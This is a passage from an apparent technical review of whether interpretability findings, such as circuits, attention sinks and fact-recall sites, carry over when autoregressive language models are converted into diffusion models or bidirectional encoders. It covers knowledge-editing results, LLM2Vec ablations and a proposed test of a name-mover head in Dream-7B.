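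Editing gives weaker evidence about which layers are involved. Edits to Dream-7B worked over a much wider range of layers than causal tracing picked out, and the two methods' rankings of layers had a correlation of only 0.33. The best four-layer window for editing was layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B and 4 to 7 in Dream-7B, but this doesn't show that the lookup moved, because edits worked at so many layers. A successful edit shows that a change at the site can control the answer, but not that the model stored the original fact there.

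These edits don't test inheritance, because Park and Jo computed each one separately for the model that received it. A stronger test would be to compute $\Delta$ in Qwen2.5-7B and add it to the same weights in Dream-7B. The numbering of an MLP's internal units is arbitrary, so the transplanted edit could work only if both models still used nearly the same key for "Eiffel Tower" and processed the new value in nearly the same way. No published study appears to have tried this.

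### How much the key depends on the question

Editing also gives a way to measure whether rewording a question changes the key. If an edit used the key $k$ and a new question produces the key $k'$, the share of the edit that the new question activates is

$$\alpha=\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

$\alpha$ is 1 for the original key and should be near 0 for an unrelated key. In an autoregressive model, $\alpha$ stays at exactly 1 when only the words after the subject change.

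Guo and colleagues measured $\alpha$ for 1,000 edits in LLaDA-8B, using a key averaged over several surrounding contexts. On average, $\alpha$ was 0.61 for paraphrased questions and 0.03 for questions about other subjects. The key therefore depends mostly on the subject, but also substantially on the wording or context. We can't separate the effects of wording and context from the 0.61 average, because a paraphrase may also change the words before the subject, which would alter the key in an autoregressive model too.

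They also built a broader edit, which uses many versions of the same sentence with parts of the relation masked. Across single-token and longer answers combined, it raised success on paraphrases from 54% to 68% in LLaDA-8B and from 72% to 99% in Dream-7B. An edit counts as successful here if the model prefers the new answer to the old one, which is easier than generating it. They explain the improvement mainly by the broader edit covering more of the keys that a fact can have. But in LLaDA-8B, $\alpha$ for paraphrases rose only from 0.61 to 0.62, while the effect on the answer more than doubled. Most of the improvement seems to have come from a better value, so it is poor evidence that the wrong key held back the simpler edit.

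No one has published a measurement of $\alpha$ for Dream-7B. The parent's key is the same in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by", so comparing Dream-7B's keys in these two sentences would be enough to show how far its key has moved from the parent's.

### Longer answers

In diffusion models, edits that work for single-token answers often fail for longer ones. Park and Jo tested 200 facts at each answer length. The corrected columns in the table show results for a modified editing method, and all figures are percentages of edits that produced the full new answer.

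| Tokens in answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B | Dream-7B, corrected | LLaMA-2-7B | DiffuLLaMA-7B | DiffuLLaMA-7B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97 | – | 92 | 99 | – |
| 2 | 99 | 88 | 99 | 87 | 65 | 87 |
| 3 | 97 | 47 | 90 | 87 | 54 | 78 |
| 4 | 95 | 34 | 80 | 79 | 52 | 71 |

LLaDA-8B falls from 92% to 27% over the same lengths, so the problem isn't specific to converted models.

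The cause is the partly filled answers that a diffusion model produces during generation. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model answer that Lionel Messi plays for "Inter Miami". The simple method searches for a value that makes the model predict both words while both are masked. During generation, the model might fill in "Inter" first. It must then predict "Miami" from a sentence that already contains "Inter", and the edit was never fitted to that input. The autoregressive version doesn't have this problem because it fits each word of the answer with the preceding words in place.

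Park and Jo checked this explanation in LLaDA-8B. They took edits for which the model predicted every answer token correctly from a fully masked answer, then filled in the correct first token. At least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% of cases for two-token answers, 35% for three and 53% for four. An earlier mistake by the model can't explain these errors, because the filled-in token was correct.

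The correction fits the new value to answers with randomly chosen tokens already filled in. It also uses more optimisation steps, so Park and Jo gave the simple method the same number of steps in LLaDA-8B as a control. On four-token answers, extra steps alone raised success from 27% to 39%, and the full correction raised it to 73%. For Dream-7B, they also allowed larger edits and reported no matching control, so some of the gain there may come from edit size.

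The order of generation has little effect on whether editing works. When LLaDA-8B was made to generate its answers from left to right, the simple method succeeded on only 25% of four-token answers. The parent's editing method would therefore probably still fail on a converted model that generates from left to right like its parent.

The correction restores most of the performance without changing which layers the method edits, so this failure doesn't mean that the lookup site was lost in conversion. The failure does show that a diffusion model's recall can change partway through an answer. In Dream-7B, unlike in Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state at "Messi" can change once "Inter" appears, so the key may change too. Alternatively, the key may stay much the same while the prediction at the remaining blank becomes less sensitive to the edit. Measuring $\alpha$ before and after "Inter" appears would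 distinguish these possibilities.

### Reverse questions

An autoregressive model that has learned "A is B" often can't recall A when given B. The same is true of edited facts. After an edit that makes Lyon the capital of France, the model may still fail to complete "Lyon is the capital of" with "France", because the edit changed what the model retrieves at "France" and the reverse prompt starts from "Lyon".

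A diffusion model can learn both directions from one sentence, by masking either the object or the subject. When Guo and colleagues masked the subject in LLaDA-8B and left the object visible, the early effect moved to the object, with the same spike in layer-0 attention. The model seems to use whichever entity it can see as the starting point for its lookup. They did not repeat this trace in Dream-7B, but they did edit both models and test them on reverse questions:

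| Edit | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 22.4% |
| Forward direction only | 20.1% | 22.5% |
| Both directions | 73.0% | 42.0% |
| Both directions, many masked versions | 83.6% | 63.2% |

Each score is the share of questions on which the model prefers the subject of the edited fact to a competing subject, so the unedited Dream-7B's score of 20.3% doesn't mean that it already knew a fifth of the new facts.

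Editing a fact only in the forward direction had no effect on reverse questions in either model. Bidirectional attention alone therefore doesn't make a fact reversible, and the editor has to write a separate association at the object. In LLaDA-8B, reverse questions activated only 8% of a forward edit, compared with 56% once the edit included a reverse key.

Guo and colleagues didn't edit Qwen2.5-7B, the model Dream-7B was converted from, so it is harder to tell whether Dream-7B gained this ability through conversion. They cite published results for two other autoregressive models, GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B, in which editing raised scores on reverse questions by at most 2.9 points, but those results come from different sets of edits. The editing methods also weren't given the reversed sentence as a second fact to write. A fair comparison would write both "The capital of France is Lyon" and "Lyon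 is the capital of France" into Qwen2.5-7B. If its reverse score then rose as far as Dream-7B's, that would mean both models can hold both associations, and the advantage of conversion is that one sentence is enough to write them.

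## Decoders turned into bidirectional encoders

A model converted to diffusion still predicts words, so researchers can trace the source of an answer such as "Paris". A bidirectional encoder returns a vector instead. Its last stage of training usually works by comparing whole texts and no longer rewards it for predicting a particular word. A circuit that once produced "Mary" might survive, go unused, or change to help compute the vector.

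Researchers often call autoregressive models "decoders", and describe making them bidirectional as turning a decoder into an encoder. This conversion usually takes far less training than conversion to a diffusion model. Most of the evidence about the converted models consists of task scores. A few studies compare hidden states, and the experiments closest to causal tests block attention to one token or freeze whole groups of layers. No published study appears to have traced a circuit, tested individual heads or located fact recall in a converted encoder.

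### The LLM2Vec recipe

BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) published the best-known early recipe in *LLM2Vec*. They converted the chat or instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, along with Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a smaller model derived from LLaMA-2-7B.

They first remove the causal mask. They then hide some tokens in Wikipedia passages and train the model to predict each one from the position before it, the same output shift as in Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B. They chose Wikipedia because the original models had presumably already read it, so the training should teach them little beyond how to use later words. New training text is therefore a smaller confound here than in diffusion conversion.

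This stage trains only low-rank adapters (LoRA), as Kuiper and Bagheri did in their diffusion conversions. For each adapted weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $W$ stays frozen and the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ have an inner dimension of $r=16$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The masked training lasts 1,000 steps with 32 sequences each, which takes 100 minutes on one GPU for a 7B model.

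The last step is contrastive training. The model reads each sentence twice, with a different random 30% of activations switched off each time, and averages the hidden states over the sentence. This gives two vectors, $h_i$ and $h_i'$, for sentence $i$. In its standard form, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\lambda\cos(h_i,h_i')}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda\cos(h_i,h_j')}}$$

where $j$ runs over all sentences in the batch and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Training pulls the two vectors for one sentence together and pushes different sentences apart.

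The contrastive loss depends only on the angles between vectors, so rotating all of them together leaves it unchanged. Training on it therefore does not force the final hidden states to stay aligned with the decoder's original output matrix. The logit lens, which uses that matrix, could produce nonsense on the finished encoder even if the circuit in earlier layers were intact.

### Removing the mask without training

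BehnamGhader and colleagues also measured performance after each step and with some steps left out. The table gives average scores on 15 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark that tests text vectors on search, clustering, sentence similarity and other uses.

| Mask and training | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, no training | 33.0 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Mask removed, no training | 30.3 | 38.2 | 50.1 |
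| Mask removed, masked training | 42.1 | 48.0 | 53.9 |
| Causal mask, contrastive training | 45.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Mask removed, contrastive training only | 44.5 | 44.1 | 60.3 |
| Mask removed, masked then contrastive training | 52.4 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Removing the causal mask harmed both LLaMA models but helped Mistral-7B. LLaMA-3-8B dropped the most, from 44.0 to 30.6 on the full benchmark of 56 datasets. With the causal mask removed, contrastive training worked well on LLaMA-2-7B only after the masked training, which made almost no difference for Mistral-7B.

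Information about single words survived the removal of LLaMA-2-7B's causal mask better than information about how words fit together. BehnamGhader and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the model's final hidden states. Without the mask, the score for grouping words into phrases fell from 88.2 to 78.2, while the score for naming parts of speech fell from 91.5 to 90.6.

The researchers ran a Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the causal mask, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two hidden states at every layer and position.

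The similarity was low at almost every layer and position in Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, but very high throughout Mistral-7B. Two other test paragraphs showed the same contrast, and other versions of Mistral-7B behaved the same way. But the two LLaMA models are closely related, so they hardly count as independent cases.

The diffusion pairs lack this baseline. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing the causal mask drastically changes the hidden states without any change to the weights. If DiffuLLaMA-7B's hidden states differed from its parent's, the new objective would not necessarily be the reason.

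BehnamGhader and colleagues speculate that Mistral's developers used some bidirectional attention in pretraining, perhaps by letting the model read the first part of each text in both directions and predict the rest. The task scores fit this idea, because a model that ignored later words would keep its hidden states but wouldn't gain seven points. Mistral's training recipe is undisclosed, however, and no later study appears to have confirmed or refuted the idea. One could test it by training two small models from scratch, only one with some bidirectional attention, and then removing the causal mask from both.

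### Which layers tolerate an open mask

Later work qualifies the finding that removing the mask harms LLaMA models. In *Look Both Ways and No Sink*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the mask from only some of the layers, starting from the top, without further training. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which has 22 layers, this improved the vectors until about 19 layers were unmasked. The score dropped sharply at 20, when the change reached the bottom three layers.

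Lin and colleagues explain the drop using attention averaged over the heads in each layer. In the bottom three layers, attention is spread over the text, so opening the mask redistributes it drastically. From the fourth layer up, most attention goes to the first token, the usual attention sink, and stays there after the mask opens, so these layers change less. This account rests on layer averages from only eight sentences.

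The first-token sink may also survive conversion with training. Lin and colleagues blocked attention to the first token in some of the upper layers of two finished encoders. The score for recognising names rose from 70.7 to 85.9 in NV-Embed-V2 and from 71.5 to 80.2 in GTE-Qwen2-7B, with smaller gains on the MTEB tasks. If the sinks had moved around as they do in Dream-7B, blocking one fixed position should have made less difference.

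This is a causal test of an attention pattern, but it doesn't identify the heads involved, and the gain could come from something other than removing a sink. The researchers also used validation data to choose the number of blocked layers. When they blocked the first token in every layer of models that had no further training, the sink only moved to the second token.

### What contrastive training changes

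BehnamGhader and colleagues trained classifiers on single words, and the results give some evidence of how the contrastive step affects the hidden states. The table shows the two 7B models at each stage of the recipe.

| Model and task | Original | After masked training | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, phrases | 88.2 | 91.6 | 89.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, names | 96.6 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
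| LLaMA-2-7B, parts of speech | 91.5 | 92.6 | 90.5 |
| Mistral-7B, phrases | 87.5 | 91.2 | 90.7 |
| Mistral-7B, names | 96.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 |
| Mistral-7B, parts of speech | 90.9 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

Contrastive training lowers every score, and in LLaMA-2-7B it leaves two of the three slightly below the original model's. These losses are small compared with the gain on whole texts, where the same step raised LLaMA-2-7B's average by 11 points. A linear classifier can evidently still recover most of the information about individual words.

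The classifiers were applied only to the last layer, which contrastive training affects most directly. The same scores could come from a network whose lower layers barely changed or from one that rebuilt the information in later layers. Applying the classifiers to every layer would help distinguish these cases, but wouldn't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

Scores on whole texts become less informative as contrastive training gets stronger, so two encoders with nearly equal scores may process text quite differently. BehnamGhader and colleagues also trained the models on labelled pairs, such as questions and the passages that answer them. LLaMA-2-7B then scored 63.0 on the full benchmark with its causal mask, and 64.1 with the mask removed and masked training added. Without labelled pairs, the causal original had trailed the complete recipe by almost 11 points.

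### Whether a causal start helps

A converted decoder might outperform an encoder trained on masked text from the start if conversion preserves useful circuits. Two controlled studies found conflicting results.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained the Ettin models, which are pairs of an encoder and a decoder with the same architecture and training data. The models have up to 1 billion parameters and were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. They then trained each decoder on masked prediction for another 50 billion tokens, again predicting each masked token from the preceding position.

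On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the converted decoders did about as well as the unconverted ones. A native encoder with 400 million parameters beat a converted decoder with 1 billion. Conversion helped much more with search, but at 400 million parameters the converted model still scored slightly lower than the native encoder (41.4 versus 42.2).

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 610-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, either causally or with masking, and then gave both kinds the same amount of extra masked training. The model that started with causal training did clearly better at classifying texts and kept its lead at labelling individual words. It caught up with the other model on search and question answering.

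Both studies used about the same amount of extra training (the second study's 22,000 steps are roughly 52 billion tokens), but the original training differed in length. The conversion was over half as long as the original training in one study and about 2.5% as long in the other. Weller and colleagues suggest that causal training looks better only when data are scarce, because it gets a training signal from every token, while masked training gets one from only a fraction of them.

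That explanation is plausible but untested. The studies also differ in how many tokens they hide (15% and 40%), and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues appear to predict each hidden token at its own position. Weller and colleagues saved checkpoints every 8.5 billion tokens, so they could convert a decoder from early in its training and see whether the disadvantage disappears.

Both studies report only task scores, so neither shows whether the converted models still use their parents' circuits.

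Work on Google's Gemma models suggests that causally trained networks can learn to use later words with little training. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters did better on most tasks of a language-understanding benchmark when fine-tuned with bidirectional attention than with causal attention.

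Second, the inherited weights are useful. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes models in which an encoder processes the prompt and a decoder generates the answer. Adapting existing decoders for both roles worked better than training from scratch on 8 trillion tokens, except at the smallest sizes. Keeping the encoder causal lowered scores by 4.1 points after pretraining and 4.7 after instruction tuning.

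### A lasting mark in the lower layers

In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) come closer to the question of which internal circuits survive, but they started with encoders rather than decoders. They trained the encoders causally on biomedical text, then returned to masked training, while their control used masked training throughout. On eight French tasks, the smaller model averaged 61.6 with the causal phase and 58.9 without it.

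They compared the two models' hidden states with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' hidden states for the same inputs, with each column's mean subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 for identical structure and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Like the layer-to-layer similarity profiles, CKA is unaffected by rotation, so it can't show whether two models use the same directions.

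In layers 0 to 7, the detour model and the control differed more than nine times as much as two masked-only models trained with different random seeds. Across all layers, the divergences (1 minus CKA) were much closer, at about 56.5% between the detour model and the control and 49.7% between the two seeds. The detour model's overall divergence from the control changed by only 0.6 percentage points during 8 billion further tokens of masked training, so this training did not erase the effect.

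When Touchent and de la Clergerie then froze layers 0 to 7 during the causal phase, the benefit of the detour disappeared. It remained when they froze layers 8 to 14 instead. This is good causal evidence that the benefit depends on changes in the lower layers, but it doesn't show which heads or MLPs matter or what they do.

For a converted decoder, the causal phase is the whole of pretraining, so it seems likely to have a lasting effect on the lower layers. But the study doesn't show whether specific circuits survive, because it compares the detour model with a model that never had a causal phase. Measuring that would require comparing the detour model with its own checkpoint from the end of the causal phase, before masked training resumed.

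### Predicting from the preceding position

LLM2Vec, Ettin's converted decoders, Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B all keep the output shift, but the shift preserves more of the original task in some than in others.

In diffusion training with the plain loss, the position that makes the prediction holds a mask for half of the training weight on average. For the LLaMA models, LLM2Vec selects 20% of the tokens for prediction and masks four fifths of those. It predicts each selected token from the position before it, which holds a mask only about 16% of the time. The model usually predicts from a real word, as its parent did, so the parent's circuits should remain more useful than in diffusion training. Mistral-7B is an exception because its version for whole texts is trained with 80% of the tokens hidden.

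Unlike diffusion training, LLM2Vec also trains the LLaMA models to predict some tokens that are visible in the input, because it leaves a tenth of the tokens selected for prediction unchanged. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the easiest way to predict a visible token is to copy it from the next position, which the causal mask would have prevented. This rewards a head that attends one token to the right, like the next-token heads that Catruna and Radoi found in small diffusion models.

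Indirect evidence suggests that the model moves information this way. BehnamGhader and colleagues used classifiers to label each word from the positions one step to the left of its tokens, and the classifiers did better on the model after masked training than on the original. The state before a word therefore holds enough information to label that word. Comparing classifiers on these positions and on the word's own positions in the same model would show whether the information moved or became available in both places.

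The shared position also allows one set of weights to do both next-word and masked prediction. *GPT or BERT* (2024) trained single models from scratch on a mixture of the two. The models did best on bidirectional tests when the mixture had at most one causal example for every seven masked ones, and best on causal tests when it was more even. So masked training need not destroy next-word prediction, though too much masked training probably weakens it. Restoring the causal mask in an LLM2Vec model and measuring its next-word loss would be a quick first test of how much of this ability survived.

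### A circuit study for a converted encoder

The missing study could compare the 400-million-parameter Ettin decoder with the encoder that Weller and colleagues made from it, using the native Ettin encoder of the same size as the control. The native encoder has the same architecture and training data, so it is a much closer match than LLaDA-8B is for Dream-7B. Each model has 28 layers of 16 heads, which gives about 317,000 edges by the counting method used for GPT-2 small, a third as many as Qwen2.5-7B.

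The study could start with the store sentence, ending in a mask. Because of the output shift, both the decoder and the converted encoder should predict "Mary" at the position of "to". Researchers would trace the circuit in each model on several resamples of the prompts, using the gradient method Kong and colleagues used. They would then test how much of the lead for "Mary" remains when only the decoder's circuit is active in the converted model. A second control would be the same decoder after next-word training on 50 billion more tokens.

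A faster first pass could use the method from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and Yang, 2025), which learns a gate for every head and classifies heads as helping a task, interfering with it or making no difference. Here, that means learning 448 gates instead of computing 317,000 edge scores. Nam and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-3 models and found that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, so the comparison should cover sets of heads as well as single ones.

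The harder part comes after contrastive training, when there is no longer a meaningful score for "Mary". The researchers could instead give the encoder a text such as "Anna and Mary went to the store. Anna gave her a toy." Its vector $q$ should be closer to the vector for "Mary received a toy" than to the one for "Anna received a toy":

$$m=\cos(q,\,s_{\text{Mary}})-\cos(q,\,s_{\text{Anna}})$$

The same tracing and ablation methods work with $m$ in place of the difference between two logits. If the decoder's name mover heads also raised $m$, the encoder would be reusing them for a new purpose. If ablating them lowered the score for "Mary" before contrastive training but left $m$ unchanged afterwards, the circuit would have survived the switch to bidirectional attention but lost its role during contrastive training.

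A direct comparison of encoder conversion and diffusion conversion should start both from the same weights. DiffuLLaMA-7B was converted from the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, while LLM2Vec used the chat version. Repeating LLM2Vec's masked training on the base version should take under two hours on one GPU and would produce an encoder derived from the same weights as DiffuLLaMA-7B.

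## When a finding about the original model can be carried over

Tracing circuits afresh in every converted model would be slow, so it is tempting to reuse what researchers know about the original. The reasoning would be that Qwen2.5-7B has a certain circuit, Dream-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights, and so Dream-7B has the circuit too. That conclusion needs five further premises:

1. The converted model still shows the behaviour.
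2. The same components still cause it.
3. Those components still carry the same information.
4. The inputs on which researchers studied the circuit still occur while the converted model generates text.
5. The measuring tool works on the converted model as it did on the original.

Small doubts about each of the five premises add up. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 59%.

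Some uses of a finding depend on less staying the same after conversion. Switching off a head to remove an ability requires the head to still cause the behaviour in the converted model, but its encoding of information can change. Reading names from the head's output with a classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B also requires the head to encode names as it did in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Where each premise could fail

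Conversion often preserves behaviour, as it largely did for indirect object identification in Dream-7B. But Kuiper and Bagheri's adapter-based conversion of Qwen2.5-7B lost much of the original model's ability in code and mathematics. Such a loss is easy to see because the score drops towards chance.

A circuit can change while the model's score stays stable. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) examines small networks that start to generalise suddenly, late in training. Their circuits kept changing after test accuracy had jumped, and reaching 90% of this later change took a median of 1,250 to 1,850 more training steps.

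Dream-7B does badly on indirect object identification without the edges it shares with Qwen2.5-7B, which is the best evidence that the same components still cause a behaviour after conversion. The best counterevidence comes from Countdown, where the two models' circuits share almost no edges. If the same components no longer caused the behaviour, a head could look unchanged but have no effect on the answer when ablated. Something similar can happen in ordinary post-training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, bypasses an existing ability without removing it.

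A head can also remain necessary but carry different information after conversion. Suppose that ablating a head still hurts the model, but replacing its output with its output on a sentence about other people doesn't change which name the model prefers. The head might then indicate that a name should come next, but not which one. The head in DiffuLLaMA-7B that still favours "Sarah" does suggest that some information survives, although names generally stand out less after conversion.

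The evidence on whether the inputs still match is mixed. Park and Jo edited facts in Dream-7B, nearly all of them with single-token answers, and 93% to 95% of the edits worked across generation lengths and step counts between 8 and 32. But when answers are longer, edits often fail once part of the answer is in place.

Dream-7B may be sensitive to the form of its input even when the answer is a single word. To sort their tasks, Kong and colleagues measured entropy twice, once given only the words before the answer and once given everything except the answer. In the indirect-object sentences, nothing follows the final name, so the two measurements should agree, but the first was 3.44 and the second was 4.19. Something about the input, perhaps masks or padding after the name, must have changed the prediction. A circuit traced with one form of input may therefore not be the circuit the model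 uses with the other.

Even if a circuit survives conversion, the tool used to find it may miss it. Three methods of locating fact recall agree closely on Dream-7B, but causal tracing poorly predicts which of its layers are best to edit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that the circuit a researcher recovers depends on the ablation rule, the metric, the data and the estimator, even when the weights are fixed.

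Masking also complicates ablation, because a head's average output in a diffusion model may depend on how many words are masked. Replacing the head's output on heavily masked text with its average from intact text could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task, making the head seem more important than it is.

### The analogy with ordinary fine-tuning

The main reason to hope that a finding will carry over is that circuits often survive ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* identified 72 heads in Llama-7B that track which object is in which box. With all other heads ablated, these 72 matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. The same heads recovered 97% of the accuracy of a version fine-tuned on conversations and 88% to 89% of the accuracy of two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero.

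The two arithmetic models had their own circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. Llama-7B could also use information from either arithmetic model. It matched that model's accuracy when the researchers pasted in the outputs of the heads that model uses to fetch the object's name.

However, these experiments kept every MLP active, so they could show that the heads still worked, but a change in how the MLPs contribute could easily have gone undetected. That matters for Dream-7B, where most of the strongest edges for indirect object identification run from one MLP to another.

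Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, repeated the comparison on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. After three epochs of fine-tuning on the task, the correct name's average lead over the other name had risen to 11.56 logits, and the original circuit alone still produced a lead of about 9.3. Most of the rest came from new components that took on roles already present in the original circuit, such as a backup name mover that had become a regular name mover.

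This was a favourable case, because GPT-2 small could already do the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks that the original models did badly. In Pythia-1.4B, most components stayed in the circuit, but the edges changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Part of that difference comes from how change is measured, because a component counts as staying in the circuit if any one of its edges does. Still, learning a new ability seems to rearrange a circuit more than improving an existing one does.

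Wang, Hu and colleagues also found little change in the early layers after fine-tuning, whereas the converted models' Countdown circuits gained most of their new structure there. At least for Countdown, conversion doesn't seem to have the same effect as more ordinary fine-tuning.

A circuit can weaken even when a model continues training on next-word prediction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B, an autoregressive model, through about 4 trillion tokens of training. It uses a necessity score to measure how much a task depends on a circuit. For the indirect object identification circuit, the score was 50% to 70% for most of training, but 9% to 13% after a final phase of about 51 billion tokens of curated text.

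That phase was shorter than the conversion of LLaMA-2-7B, which took 65 billion tokens. The old heads may still work despite the drop, because the test looks for components that recur across nearly all examples, and different sentences may have come to rely on different components. But the result makes it risky to attribute every change after conversion to the attention mask.

The changed mask also weakens the analogy with ordinary fine-tuning. When ordinary fine-tuning begins, every attention head receives the same inputs as before, so a useful circuit still works and small weight changes can strengthen it. Removing the causal mask changes those inputs immediately, and drastically in LLaMA-2-7B, so conversion may start with a damaged circuit. Training can then repair that circuit or form a different one that uses later words, which the causal mask had blocked.

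A damaged circuit can recover in the same attention heads. Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on sentences whose final name they had replaced with a random one, and the name-mover heads lost their ability to copy the right name. Training for a few passes on correct sentences restored the original mechanism. But GPT-2 small was relearning the same task under the same causal mask. A converted model has to fill blanks anywhere in a text, so reusing the old heads may no longer be the easiest way to reduce its training loss.

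The fine-tuning results are therefore a good reason to check the original heads first, but they don't justify assuming that those heads still do the same job in Dream-7B.

### Convergence as a second route

A finding could carry over even if conversion erased the original circuit, if diffusion training builds the same structure from any starting weights. The finding would then also apply to diffusion models trained from scratch, such as LLaDA-8B.

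Fact recall is the best example of a finding that carries over, because LLaDA-8B and autoregressive models both rely on early MLP layers for it. The layers match only approximately. When Park and Jo edited facts, the best four-layer window was layers 1 to 4 in LLaMA-3-8B and layers 4 to 7 in LLaDA-8B, though both models have 32 layers. Induction is a weaker example, because the small native diffusion models perform it using words from both sides of the masked position.

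Training can also produce the same behaviour with different circuits. In the study of sudden generalisation, 32 networks were trained on each of two tasks with different random seeds, and no two networks had the same circuit. The circuits' average similarity was 0.18 to 0.20, close to the level expected for unrelated circuits. The measure compares the circuits' frequency patterns, so the networks may still have used the same general method.

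*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that the rule for updating the weights also affects whether networks learn the same addition task with concentrated or distributed circuits. The networks with concentrated circuits then learned subtraction in 536 to 616 passes through the data, while those with distributed circuits needed 1,408 to 1,572. On multiplication, all of these networks needed at least 1,800 passes, compared with 1,200 for a network trained from scratch.

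An old circuit can help or hinder later learning, so a converted model might end up with a circuit unlike both its parent's and a native diffusion model's. These were toy networks, and large language models may converge more strongly. But carrying a finding over on the basis of convergence would require evidence that next-word training and diffusion training lead to the same circuit. Evidence that autoregressive models converge with one another, as the Pythia models do on name movers, doesn't show this.

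If separately trained models tend to develop the same mechanisms, that can support a general claim, such as that early MLPs look up facts at the subject tokens. But a claim about a particular numbered head in Dream-7B still depends on that head having kept its function from the original model.

### Checking a name head in Dream-7B

Suppose a researcher wants to assume that head 11 of layer 23 copies the indirect object to the output in Dream-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, this head's edge to the output ranks third in Kong and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification, and the logit lens gives "Ben" as the head's top word.

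The researcher should first confirm in Qwen2.5-7B that the head copies the right name, because it might simply favour names in general. When "John gave a toy to" becomes "Mary gave a toy to", the head should switch from raising "Mary" to raising "John". If it doesn't, the claim fails in the original model and can't be carried over. The head also takes part in six of Qwen2.5-7B's 30 strongest edges for Countdown, so the claim should cover only sentences of this kind.

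The published edge lists suggest, before any new experiment, that head 11 may not have the same role in Dream-7B. It is missing from the model's 30 strongest edges for the task, and the third-strongest edge comes from head 10 of the same layer. This could be a coincidence, but Qwen2.5-7B's heads share keys and values in groups of seven, and heads 10 and 11 belong to the same group, so the role may have moved to head 10. Since 30 edges are a tiny part of the network, the list can't rule out head 11, and the researcher should test both heads.

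The easiest new check is to test Dream-7B's behaviour. The researcher gives it several hundred sentences with one mask after "to", varying which name comes first and which person gives the toy. The finding should not be carried over if Dream-7B is right only about half the time, or if it tends to pick whichever name comes second. Its published accuracy of 90.2% suggests it would pass, though the researcher should report results for each name order separately.

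Ablation comes next. The researcher replaces the head's output at "to" with its average over sentences that have unrelated names but the same pattern of masks. If $m$ is the lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits and $m_{-h}$ is the lead without head $h$, the share of the lead that the head supplies is

$$\frac{m-m_{-h}}{m}$$

Measuring the drop as a share of the original lead allows for different logit scales in the two models. For example, a drop from 4 to 3 in Qwen2.5-7B is 25%, while a drop from 2 to 1.9 in Dream-7B is 5%. The other heads in layer 23 serve as controls.

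A small loss after removing the head doesn't show that it no longer matters, because backup heads may take over. The researcher should also ablate Qwen2.5-7B's late name heads together in both models. The finding about head 11 doesn't carry over if the head matters in Qwen2.5-7B but removing it from Dream-7B, alone or with the group, has no more effect than removing the controls. If head 10 has the effect instead, the role has survived in a different head, but the claim about head 11 still doesn't carry over.

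If the head still matters, the researcher can test its information by patching between the models, which requires running both. Dream-7B reads the original sentence, whose answer is "Mary". The researcher replaces the head's output with the output from a sentence whose answer is "John", taken first from Dream-7B itself and then from Qwen2.5-7B. The useful number compares the two effects:

$$r=\frac{m-m_{\text{Qwen}}}{m-m_{\text{Dream}}}$$

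Here $m$ is Dream-7B's original lead for "Mary", and the subscripts show which model supplied the new output. If the lead is 2 and falls to 1.2 with Dream-7B's own output and to 1.4 with Qwen2.5-7B's, then $r$ is 0.75. Qwen2.5-7B's output should first be rescaled to the usual size in Dream-7B, because a difference in size alone could change the result.

The claim fails if the head's output from Dream-7B has no effect, because the head then doesn't carry the choice of name. If the output from Dream-7B has an effect but the output from Qwen2.5-7B doesn't, the head may still do the same job with a different encoding. The researcher could then keep the claim about the head's role but couldn't reuse a classifier or steering direction from Qwen2.5-7B.

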